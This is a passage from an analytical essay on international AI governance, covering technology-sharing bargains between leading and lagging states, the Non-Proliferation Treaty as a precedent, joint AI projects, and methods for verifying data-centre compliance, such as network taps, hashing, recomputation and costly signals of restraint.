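The deal also ends with the leader winning, and sharing can make the leader's promises credible only until then. If the breakthrough confers a decisive strategic advantage, the laggard has agreed to depend on the leader's goodwill afterwards in exchange for a steady supply of older technology. It might prefer to attack, an option that Stafford and Trager leave for future work.

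The model also makes the laggard's position stronger than it would be in practice, because the laggard can stop research for twenty periods and then resume at full speed. A real laboratory that closed would lose its engineers, and knowledge of a training method is of little use without chips. To keep its leverage, the laggard would need to maintain a working AI industry. In a footnote, Stafford and Trager suggest that it might do this by continuing research in related areas that didn't bring it too close to the breakthrough.

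### When one side can't see what the other is doing

In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It can't use its findings widely without revealing the research, and an accident would also expose it. Under some parameter values, the laggard does better by cheating, so the leader never offers the deal. But if the breakthrough is probably far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, secret research isn't worthwhile, and the deal holds even though the leader can't check for cheating.

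In another extension, the laggard can't tell whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals instead of after each success. This can work too, but it may end if the leader is unlucky and goes so long without progress that it has nothing left to share, because the laggard can't distinguish that from reneging.

These results weaken the case for very intrusive inspection, which Coe and Vaynman think states often refuse. But in each extension, only one side is unable to observe the other. Stafford and Trager don't report what happens when neither can observe the other, which is closer to the position of two secretive governments. They also admit that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice.

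### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that many more states might soon have nuclear weapons. Today only nine do, although about forty could build them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they regard as a technology-sharing bargain.

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. In 1958 American intelligence had judged some of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final text obliges its parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. In return, states without the bomb had to accept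 IAEA inspection.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this. Several states were close enough to a bomb to make the superpowers offer something, and most were far enough from one to accept. The model fits reasonably but loosely, because the nuclear powers had already won their race, whereas the leader in the model hasn't. Many states also had an ally's nuclear protection, which may have mattered more to them than reactors. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the treaty as a delicate balance between disarmament, non-proliferation and the sharing of peaceful technology. The nuclear powers set no date for their own disarmament and still have their weapons, which shows that a promise can go unfulfilled when the weaker parties have no means of enforcing it.

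The historian Dane Swango entirely rejects the idea that the treaty was a bargain. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping the states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. But he records that many countries refused to join unless they got something in return, which is close to what Stafford and Trager's argument requires.

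A more serious objection is that civil nuclear aid spread the ability to make weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies, including Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), as evidence that states receiving such aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* reached a similar conclusion about sensitive nuclear assistance, as did Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow about the IAEA's technical help. Trager's *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* acknowledges a robust debate about whether the regime has done more harm than good.

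Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. The two findings are compatible, since a reactor can make a weapons programme more tempting while the treaty gives a government a reason to resist. Rebecca Davis Gibbons adds that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most suppliers made their help conditional on treaty membership, and that this persuaded some states to join. The net effect is hard to estimate from such studies, partly because a government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor.

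A 2004 United Nations report estimated that at least forty states could build nuclear weapons at relatively short notice if the treaty's constraints disappeared. In Stafford and Trager's model, this ability is the leverage that makes suppliers keep their commitments, while Fuhrmann would see it as harm the suppliers had caused.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other governments, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI, such as money, medicines or monitored use of a model, without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient. Power-sharing does change that balance, for instance by giving another state unmonitored use of the best models or a say in how the leading state uses them. The two overlap, since enough money also gives a state power. The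 essay suggests that benefits may be enough for modest requests, but that a state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme will probably want power.

Stafford and Trager's model helps to explain why. What a laggard can lose at any moment gives it no hold over the leader.

| What the leader shares | Can the leader take it back? | Does it help the laggard resume the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop future payments | Only if the laggard spends it on AI |
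| Use of a model on the leader's computers | Yes, at once | Hardly, after a cut-off |
| Defensive or medical models, with their weights | No | A little |
| Older training methods | No | Yes |
| Chips delivered to the laggard | Not without force or a built-in lock | Yes |
| A vote over the leader's models | Yes, if the leader holds the chips and weights | No, but it may slow the leader |

The leader will prefer grants it can revoke, and the laggard should value them less because they can be revoked. Stafford and Trager mention access to a hosted model as another way for the leader to compensate the laggard without sharing knowledge. The laggard's scientists may learn something while the access lasts, but, as with a cash payment, the laggard's programme still falls further behind every year.

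*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to adjust the balance. The leader could share models one to three generations old, restrict what they answer, or limit how many copies the recipient runs. The exchange could also proceed in small steps. China, for example, could halt an advanced programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States reneged. This last suggestion is closest to Stafford and Trager's logic, and it would improve the data-centre deal, in which the laggard disbands its crash programme and has none to resume.

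Weaker states have other kinds of leverage, such as valuable data or a market that AI companies need. Stanford's REAP research programme warns that this leverage could shrink after a country uses it once, because providers may diversify away from that country. A laggard that receives new discoveries every year keeps gaining new leverage.

Knowledge about safety is a special case, because the giver benefits when the recipient uses it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. They think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail. A promise to share this research is fairly credible without any leverage, but for the same reason, offering it can't secure much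 restraint in return.

Governments have been selective even about sharing technology that keeps nuclear weapons safe and secure. According to Ding's *Keep your enemies safer*, the United States shared basic versions with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and complex ones with Russia from 1994 to 2007, but withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around the turn of the century. Ding argues that the features of the technology and the process of transferring it matter as well as the giver's motives. Some AI safety methods may depend so closely on how a company trains its models that explaining them would also reveal the training method.

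### Joint programmes and shared control

If rivals built the most advanced AI together, neither would have to rely on the other to keep sharing it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes an early version of this argument. It argues that competitors will race for control of a system if only one party can have it, and that systems designed for joint control should reduce that pressure. The paper describes a hypothetical system that takes in the beliefs and values of multiple users.

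In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a joint project have a monopoly on developing AGI and keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that states founded to own a global satellite communications system. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI's uses will probably be mainly commercial.

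MacAskill proposes that a small group of democracies found a joint AI project, with votes in proportion to investment and 52 per cent of the votes for the United States. That majority might persuade the United States to join, but it would also let the United States outvote all its partners, so other rules would have to protect them. Spreading the chips and the model's weights among several countries would help, provided that no country could run the model alone. China would not be a member, and a Chinese government might see the project as a stronger version of an American one.

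Including China would remove that problem and create others. Rendall and colleagues note that an international monopoly faces some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. Spreading the sites among countries, as the Baruch Plan would have done, offers less protection with AI, because a state that seized a site holding a complete copy of a model would immediately have the whole model. Joint control depends on preventing any one partner from taking the machines, the weights and the staff, which a vote on a governing board doesn't do.

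Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, laboratories would share knowledge instead of merging. The United States and China would first declare their computing power and pause new training runs. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, training would then resume under a joint regime of "total research transparency", which would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Outsiders could see nearly everything a company's own researchers see, but nobody could copy the model weights.

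The Planned Obsolescence essay *total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR employee, argues that such transparency would make dangerous practices far easier to spot. Evaluators currently have to justify each question in advance, so they can miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Researchers at competing companies, who know best what to look for, could also watch each other directly. But the essay acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. It predicts that governments will have to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors.

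*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares full transparency with three alternatives: censoring what companies share, keeping algorithms secret, and banning AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors could enforce a ban by checking the computers, so it would not require sharing algorithms. It would also stop new training runs, which the other options allow.

Transparency doesn't settle disagreements about what it reveals. In one scene in Plan A, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on an AI that learns continuously from small amounts of data, and a frantic international argument follows over whether to prohibit it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for resolving such a dispute short of destroying computing power. This gap matters because a government deciding whether to sign would want to know who makes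 the final decision.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban anyone from building a superintelligence and let only parties to the treaty own advanced chips or do supervised work with them. Access would therefore be a reward for joining, as access to civil nuclear technology was after 1974. The laggard wouldn't have to concede the final breakthrough to its rival, which is an advantage over Stafford and Trager's deal. But a leader that broke the ban could keep its chips if nobody was strong enough to take them away.

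### Would the leader be arming its rival?

Sharing technology is risky because the laggard's leverage is its ability to build dangerous AI. To make its own promise believable, the leader has to keep its rival strong enough to be a threat. If the deal then breaks down, the world has two advanced developers instead of one, and the newcomer may be the more reckless of the two. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a laggard that isn't very capable holds off using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. This is one reason to be cautious about making the laggard more capable, especially if the two states are bitter enemies.

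*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the objection. In its model, two countries pause advanced AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The follower is six months behind and at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If it secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't need the leader's ideas catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

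In Gan's main example, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring only while they would have at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating. With the original follower, they have that long until the nineteenth month of the pause, but with a follower that has equal computing power, they never do. Two countries with equal capabilities, as under Plan A, can therefore agree only if a country that cheated would need a long head start to gain a decisive lead. If it needed twelve months of secret work, the pause could last about a year, and if it needed only six, the pause could not begin. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts, but a more capable follower would very likely shorten the time available to respond.

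Stafford and Trager reply that the leader should compare the deal with a race. Where the deal is needed, the laggard would otherwise do its own research, and on average its knowledge would grow just as fast. It would also test untried technology and cause accidents of its own. On this view, the second developer exists with or without the deal, and the deal keeps it away from the most dangerous work.

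That is a good reply when the laggard is close and determined, as China seems to be. It fails when the laggard would have given up, or when export controls would have held it back, and a leader may not know which kind of laggard it faces. It also leaves out dangers that depend on the absolute level of the laggard's technology rather than on the gap between the two sides. For example, a model that can help terrorists make a biological weapon is no safer because another country has a better one.

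Choosing carefully what to share can reduce the risk. Gan's results suggest that a laggard relying partly on the leader's older discoveries leaves more time for a response than one that makes the same initial progress through its own research. This favours sharing tested methods after a delay and counts against sharing chips. In his model, a verified agreement to do equal amounts of safety research also helps, extending cooperation from 18.9 months to 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would let even the follower with equal computing power enter an agreement. For the most dangerous technologies, Stafford and Trager themselves think a complete ban on some research may be better for humanity than any sharing.

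## Checking compliance while revealing little

Any of these deals would be easier to accept if an inspector could learn whether the host had kept a rule but little else. Nuclear engineers have built devices to do this. One of them, CIVET, analyses sensor readings that could reveal much about a warhead's design, but shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

A data centre is harder to check than a warhead because it may do millions of different jobs a day, and a forbidden job can look much like a permitted one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes checking these jobs with equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. The paper is a working draft from the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

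The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can calculate the same hash, but in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the data or find different data with the same hash. A host that hands over a record's hash today therefore can't later pass off a different record as the original. Cryptographers call this a commitment, although it doesn't bind the host to any promise about the future.

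### Following one request through a check

Suppose the leader claims that one of its ten data centres ran only the workloads it declared, such as answering customers' questions with an approved model. One day a hospital asks the model to summarise a patient's notes. The check would go like this:

1. The request and the answer cross the only cable that links the AI servers to the outside world. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, calculates hashes of successive bundles of data. It has no information about which bundles belong to the hospital.
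2. The tap sends out only the hashes, and a splitter gives both governments the same copy. The leader calculates the hashes again from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.
3. The leader keeps the traffic itself, with a log of what each stretch of hashes represents.
4. Weeks later the laggard picks some hashes at random, and the hospital's are among them. The leader has to load the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
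5. This set has three small clusters. The leader trusts one, the laggard trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster confirms that the data produce the recorded hashes, then runs the hospital's request through the declared model again to see whether the same answer comes out.
6. Software checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the agreement allows this use of it. If the clusters agree, a short result goes to both governments.

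The laggard gets a long list of hashes and a verdict, but never sees the patient's notes, the model's weights or the leader's code. If the leader can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the leader may have lied about what it ran, or there may have been a technical fault. If the clusters' outputs don't match, no result comes out and the two governments have to find out why.

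This can expose a secret job because the job is of little use until its results leave the building, and declared work has to account for everything that leaves. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures how much of the output the declared work leaves unexplained. The better a permitted computation predicts each piece of output, the less hidden information that output can carry. Cankaya also suggests filling the servers' spare memory with random data and demanding pieces of it back at very short notice, which would leave a hidden job no memory to run in.

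Training a model is harder to check this way than using it to answer questions. Machines that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so engineers must either put taps around the entire cluster or take samples from very fast internal connections. This is a serious gap because the deal in the data-centre example limits training.

The repeated computation also has to match the original. AI chips round as they add up long lists of numbers, so adding in a different order gives a slightly different total. Cankaya thinks the clusters can reproduce an answer exactly if the host records a few details, such as the type of chip and the number of requests handled at once. If two parties still get different results, the method in *Verde* (2025) narrows the disagreement to one step and then to one operation. A referee can recompute that operation to settle the dispute, using about a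 hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

### How much could slip through?

The laggard doesn't need to check everything. If a fraction p of the records hide a violation and it checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With 300 random checks, a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that falsifies 1 per cent of its records. It needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1 per cent. These numbers are the same for a small data centre and a huge one, which limits the work of checking large sites.

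But a small share of a huge data centre can be enough to do important research. According to a study cited in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of advanced chip. Eight chips are 0.008 per cent of a data centre with 100,000. If hidden experiments made up the same share of the records, the laggard would need about 37,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. That may be feasible, since Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day.

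Detection also won't deter cheating unless the penalty is large enough, and false alarms make it hard to know when to impose the penalty. A hash may fail to match because of a software bug or a cosmic ray. The agreement will soon collapse if the laggard treats every mismatch as a violation, but the leader has less to fear from cheating if it can blame every mismatch on a bug. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but doesn't specify a procedure.

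Compliance verdicts can also leak information. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that a series of narrow compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The article regards it as conjecture that engineers can separate proof of compliance from the secrets around it when the opponent is a state. In Cankaya's design, the host can send the hashes in batches or at random intervals, which hides short-term patterns but probably not a busy month. Still, a rival learns much less from knowing when a data centre was busy than from reading its training code.

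### Equipment that neither side trusts

The laggard would suspect that taps made by the leader skipped incriminating traffic, while the leader would suspect that taps made by the laggard sent out secrets. Taking the taps apart might not reveal sabotage. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemistry of its silicon, without altering its layout, and that the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two hostile states could both trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

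Cankaya proposes that each government use its own processors and compare their results with the other side's, so that they don't need a chip both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the taps. Both governments have to trust only very simple, chip-free parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

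A hostile tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. The leader therefore passes the signal through its own equipment, which converts the light to electricity and back, removing any message hidden this way. The laggard gets a copy of the result and can confirm that the leader hasn't altered the hashes.

The powerful chips that repeat the computations are too complicated for anyone to trust. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but withholds the host's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't just copy it. The simple computer then compares the chips' results with the host's answer. A device could still leak one bit of information each time it failed on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

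All this depends on physical security, and an attacker can practise on a replica in secret. The system therefore still needs some human inspectors to control who enters the building, check the wiring and watch for radio signals. They would see the building and its cables but none of the computations.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for the isolated clusters. Such a proof shows that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the private data used. But the proofs are slow to generate. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or fragments of text. At that rate, 300 random checks would take the chip about 67 hours, which is tolerable, but leading models are far larger. The proofs also work with whole numbers, and nobody has worked out how to reproduce an AI chip's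 exact rounding inside a proof.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that the host produced its declared models and outputs as it says, that these have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so excellent monitoring of declared work does little to prevent cheating if hidden data centres are easy to build.

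Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification: one uses security features in the AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, a group of Chinese and Western researchers proposed a different division in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and regard the three as complementary. The labels suggest that oversight relies on people and institutions, proof on evidence that a verifier can check mathematically, and infrastructure on equipment in the data centre. The table sorts Baker and colleagues' layers and two other methods into these three types, with a rough judgement of each.

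| Method | Approach | Does it raise detection? | Does it lower exposure? | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Infrastructure | Yes, potentially more than any other | Yes, if the chips are secure | Some features are in use, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Infrastructure | Yes | Yes, if only hashes leave | Engineers are building pilots |
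| Power meters and other sensors | Infrastructure | Yes, for large jobs | Yes | Needs more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Oversight | Yes, including for hidden projects | No | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Oversight | Somewhat | No | Ready, apart from reliable lie detection |
| National intelligence | Oversight | Yes, including for hidden projects | No | In use |
| Recomputing random samples | Proof | Yes | Yes, in an isolated setting | Engineers are building pilots |
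| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof | Yes, if they are cheap enough to use often | Yes, more than any other | Slow, and only for fairly small models |

Chips with the right security features could log everything they do, which would leave the smallest margin of error. But the Chinese government would have to rely on features designed by American companies, and it already suspects that American technology is used for spying. Taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because engineers can attach them to chips already in use. The sensors measure things such as power consumption. If the declared jobs account for only 80 per cent of the computing that the power use implies, the host has to explain the rest. A small job could still go undetected if it used less computing than the margin of error.

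The people-based methods are the easiest to start. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. But these methods don't limit how much is revealed, because an engineer who reports a violation may also describe the training method, and a spy will take any useful information.

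Baker and colleagues regard the six layers as largely independent, so that each could verify compliance on its own. If three independent layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is 87.5 per cent. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on somebody inside talking. If a project employs only a few loyal people, all three may well fail together, which would make the combined chance of detection lower than 87.5 per cent.

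### What existing hardware allows

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says a promise from China to restrain its AI would be worthless. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is roughly right, for now, about the agreements that would matter most. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but they thought a few years of serious work could change this. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate, neutral data centre that both sides had checked.

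Some other agreements are easier to verify. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a project in which they pool their AI resources. States could also verify deals to share chips or knowledge about AI risks, if the giver could tolerate some misuse. But Harack and colleagues think detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would be hard to verify even after five years of effort.

Some chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, can keep a computation secret from the owner of the machine it runs on, which the industry calls confidential computing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. The organisations inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them, without either side seeing the other's data. Harack thinks regulators could use this approach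 at scale today for commercial models, but he doesn't think it would protect state secrets, because nobody designed the technology to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

For those secrets he favours the neutral data centre. The host would run its work in its own data centres and hand over only hashes, then bring selected data to the neutral site for testing. The site would also protect any secrets the inspecting side may have. The US government could run its classified test of a model's cyber abilities there without showing Chinese engineers the questions, so the Chinese developers couldn't train their model to pass. The drawback is that the host has to let its data leave the building. Cankaya's system avoids this, but it requires guarding isolated computers in every data centre, which gives a spy more places to attack. Cankaya regards the choice between the two as open.

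Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is making a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are still not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

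### Looking for a project nobody has declared

If the leader declares ten data centres, taps in those ten can't record activity in an undeclared eleventh, and no number of clean inspections can prove that there isn't one. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof.

Scher examines a particularly hard version of the problem, which is how to check a ban on certain research. Such a ban could close a gap in the data-centre deal, where the leader might find a training method that produces a far stronger model of the permitted size. Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight look for secret projects, 12 watch organisations known to have the relevant skills, five check what declared chips are doing, and three try to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. (A few of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, support verification without being a form of it.)

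For known laboratories, Scher favours AI systems that read research code and report only violations. This would catch more violations while revealing less about the research, and companies already use similar tools to find bugs. However, it is hard to prove to an outsider that the laboratory submitted all its code and that nobody tricked the reviewing AI. Resident auditors are easier to arrange, and the United States has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, but an auditor who spends all day in a laboratory will learn a lot about its work.

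Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because useful experiments need so few chips. Historically, secret weapons programmes also needed many skilled people, any of whom might talk. As AI systems take over research, a secret project needs fewer people and may eventually need only chips. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding such projects, and automation would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

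Researchers on a secret project will eventually want a large cluster, because methods that work in small experiments often fail at larger scales. The agreement would cover most large clusters, and inspectors could review the training code on declared ones for methods nobody has seen before. This wouldn't stop the secret research, but it would make the results harder to use.

Inspectors could also demand to search a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such searches at short notice, and the host state may not refuse, but no state has ever requested one. Scher speculates that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That could be true of companies and universities, but a criminal ban would hardly deter a government running the project itself. Scher acknowledges that governments could also use the same tools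 to spy on critics or suppress legitimate research.

How much doubt about compliance a government accepts is partly a political choice. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks argues that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

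### Disclosing only to a party that is bound

Another approach is to let the rival see the secret, but only after making sure that it can't exploit what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that this can work under strong assumptions.

They use an example of two countries close to war over territory. With invented numbers, suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each country. The second country has a 70 per cent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak, so war is worth 60 to it if strong and 20 if weak. The first country thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the second is strong. Offering 60 would guarantee peace and leave the first country with 40. Offering 20 would leave it with 80 if the second country is weak, but would lead to a war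 worth 20 to it if the second country is strong, for an average of 68. The first country therefore offers 20, and the second country fights if it is strong.

The second country could let inspectors in to prove that it is strong, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country wouldn't attack without knowing the location, because it would lose 20 if it guessed wrong and gain only 10 if it guessed right. Once it knew, it would attack. Letting inspectors in would therefore get the second country an offer of 60, but it would then lose 15 in the attack and be left with 45, so it refuses the inspectors and fights.

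Now suppose the first country can bind itself to offer 65 and not to attack. The second country reveals everything and gets 65 instead of 60, while the first gets 35 instead of the 20 it would get from fighting a strong army.

In the general result, each party hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other parties' devices. If all the devices match the agreed design, each one discloses its owner's secrets and carries out the deal. If one party uses a different device, the others disclose nothing to that party and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the parties can then sustain any achievable deal, including those that waste nothing, as long as it leaves each party at least as well off as under the harshest punishment.

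Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait forever. To prevent this, a practical version gives each program a small probability, ε, of cooperating without checking. A program that cheats can exploit this, but it gains at most (1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2 per cent if ε is 0.01.

The assumptions are demanding:

- Nobody can disclose false information.
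- Each party's behaviour really does follow the program it has submitted, and the other parties' programs can respond to that program.
- Showing the program doesn't give away the secrets it is supposed to protect.
- The parties start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is, and share a source of random numbers.
- They have settled on the same deal out of the many possible ones.

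DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal, and say that no current human institution or AI system has the transparency and the power to commit itself that the result requires. For governments, the inability to commit is nearly the whole problem. If the laggard could bind itself not to exploit what its inspectors saw, the leader could let them in. Cankaya's isolated computers are more realistic because they keep the secret from the laggard, so the laggard doesn't have to promise anything about how it will use the secret.

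### When the leader disconnects the taps

Even perfect checks can't stop a party from openly withdrawing. In the data-centre example, the leader could pass every random check for two years and then disconnect the taps.

The laggard would at least find out quickly, because the stream of hashes would stop at once, whereas an inspector who visited every few months might lose valuable time. But the faster warning would help only if the laggard could still respond, and it has disbanded its crash programme.

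The laggard would also have learned very little. Ordinary inspectors might have picked up something about the leader's methods, and under Stafford and Trager's bargain the laggard would have kept two years of older discoveries. A system that reveals almost nothing protects the leader's secrets but gives the laggard nothing it could use to catch up. War on the Rocks adds that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. The laggard would need some other reason to expect the leader to leave the taps connected, such as serious consequences for removing them.

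## Making a promise costly or impossible to break

Any such consequences would have to deter a leader that may by then be far stronger than it was when it signed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an especially hard version of this problem, in which the United States must convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"), even if AI had given it a decisive strategic advantage. Experts disagree about whether AI could provide such an advantage. Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve the United States by making a preventive attack less likely.

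A government can attach a penalty to breaking its promise, or give up the ability to break it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls the first a "soft" commitment device and the second a "hard" one.

### Why this promise is so hard to believe

Penalties set today may become trivial as the leader's power grows. Losing a $1 trillion deposit would be a great sacrifice for the United States now, but a much smaller one if AI had made its economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

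The government's aims may also change (the "type shift problem"). An election can bring in more aggressive leaders, and power can change the people who hold it. No official has ever had a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival can't tell from anyone's record how they would use one, and may assume the worst.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action that conveys intentions or changes incentives because it imposes a cost. Patell and Guest use a classification by Kai Quek, the political scientist who also tested commitment problems in the laboratory.

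| Signal | When the leader pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if it reneged |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a military base in an ally's territory |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | A deposit that it forfeits if it reneges |

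The base signals that a state is willing to fight for its ally. Signalling restraint is different, because the state has to show what it will not do once nobody can stop it.

### The signalling game

Patell and Guest adapt a game that Fearon used to study threats. Play goes in this order:

1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which.
2. The leader chooses a signal with a cost of m.
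3. The laggard sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack starts a war that costs each side c, and the game ends.
4. If there is no attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to dominate the laggard. Domination is worth V<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the laggard V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than a war would.

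If the leader holds back, both sides get 0, apart from any cost the leader can't avoid.

Suppose V<sub>D</sub> is 100, a war costs each side 10, and the leader has tied its hands with a penalty of 60. An aggressive leader gains 40 by dominating and paying the penalty, so it makes the promise, waits until the laggard can no longer stop it, and reneges. The cost of war doesn't restrain it, because by then the laggard has already decided not to attack. The leader will hold back only if

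m ≥ V<sub>D</sub>.

With a penalty of 100 or more, both kinds of leader make the promise and keep it, so the laggard can rely on the promise even though it still can't tell which kind it faces. The same condition applies to reducible costs, such as a deposit.

Sunk costs of any size fail to show that a leader is restrained. Suppose the laggard will attack unless the leader spends a certain sum now. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 110, because avoiding the war would also let it gain 100 later. An aggressive leader would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would, so the laggard learns nothing from the payment. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

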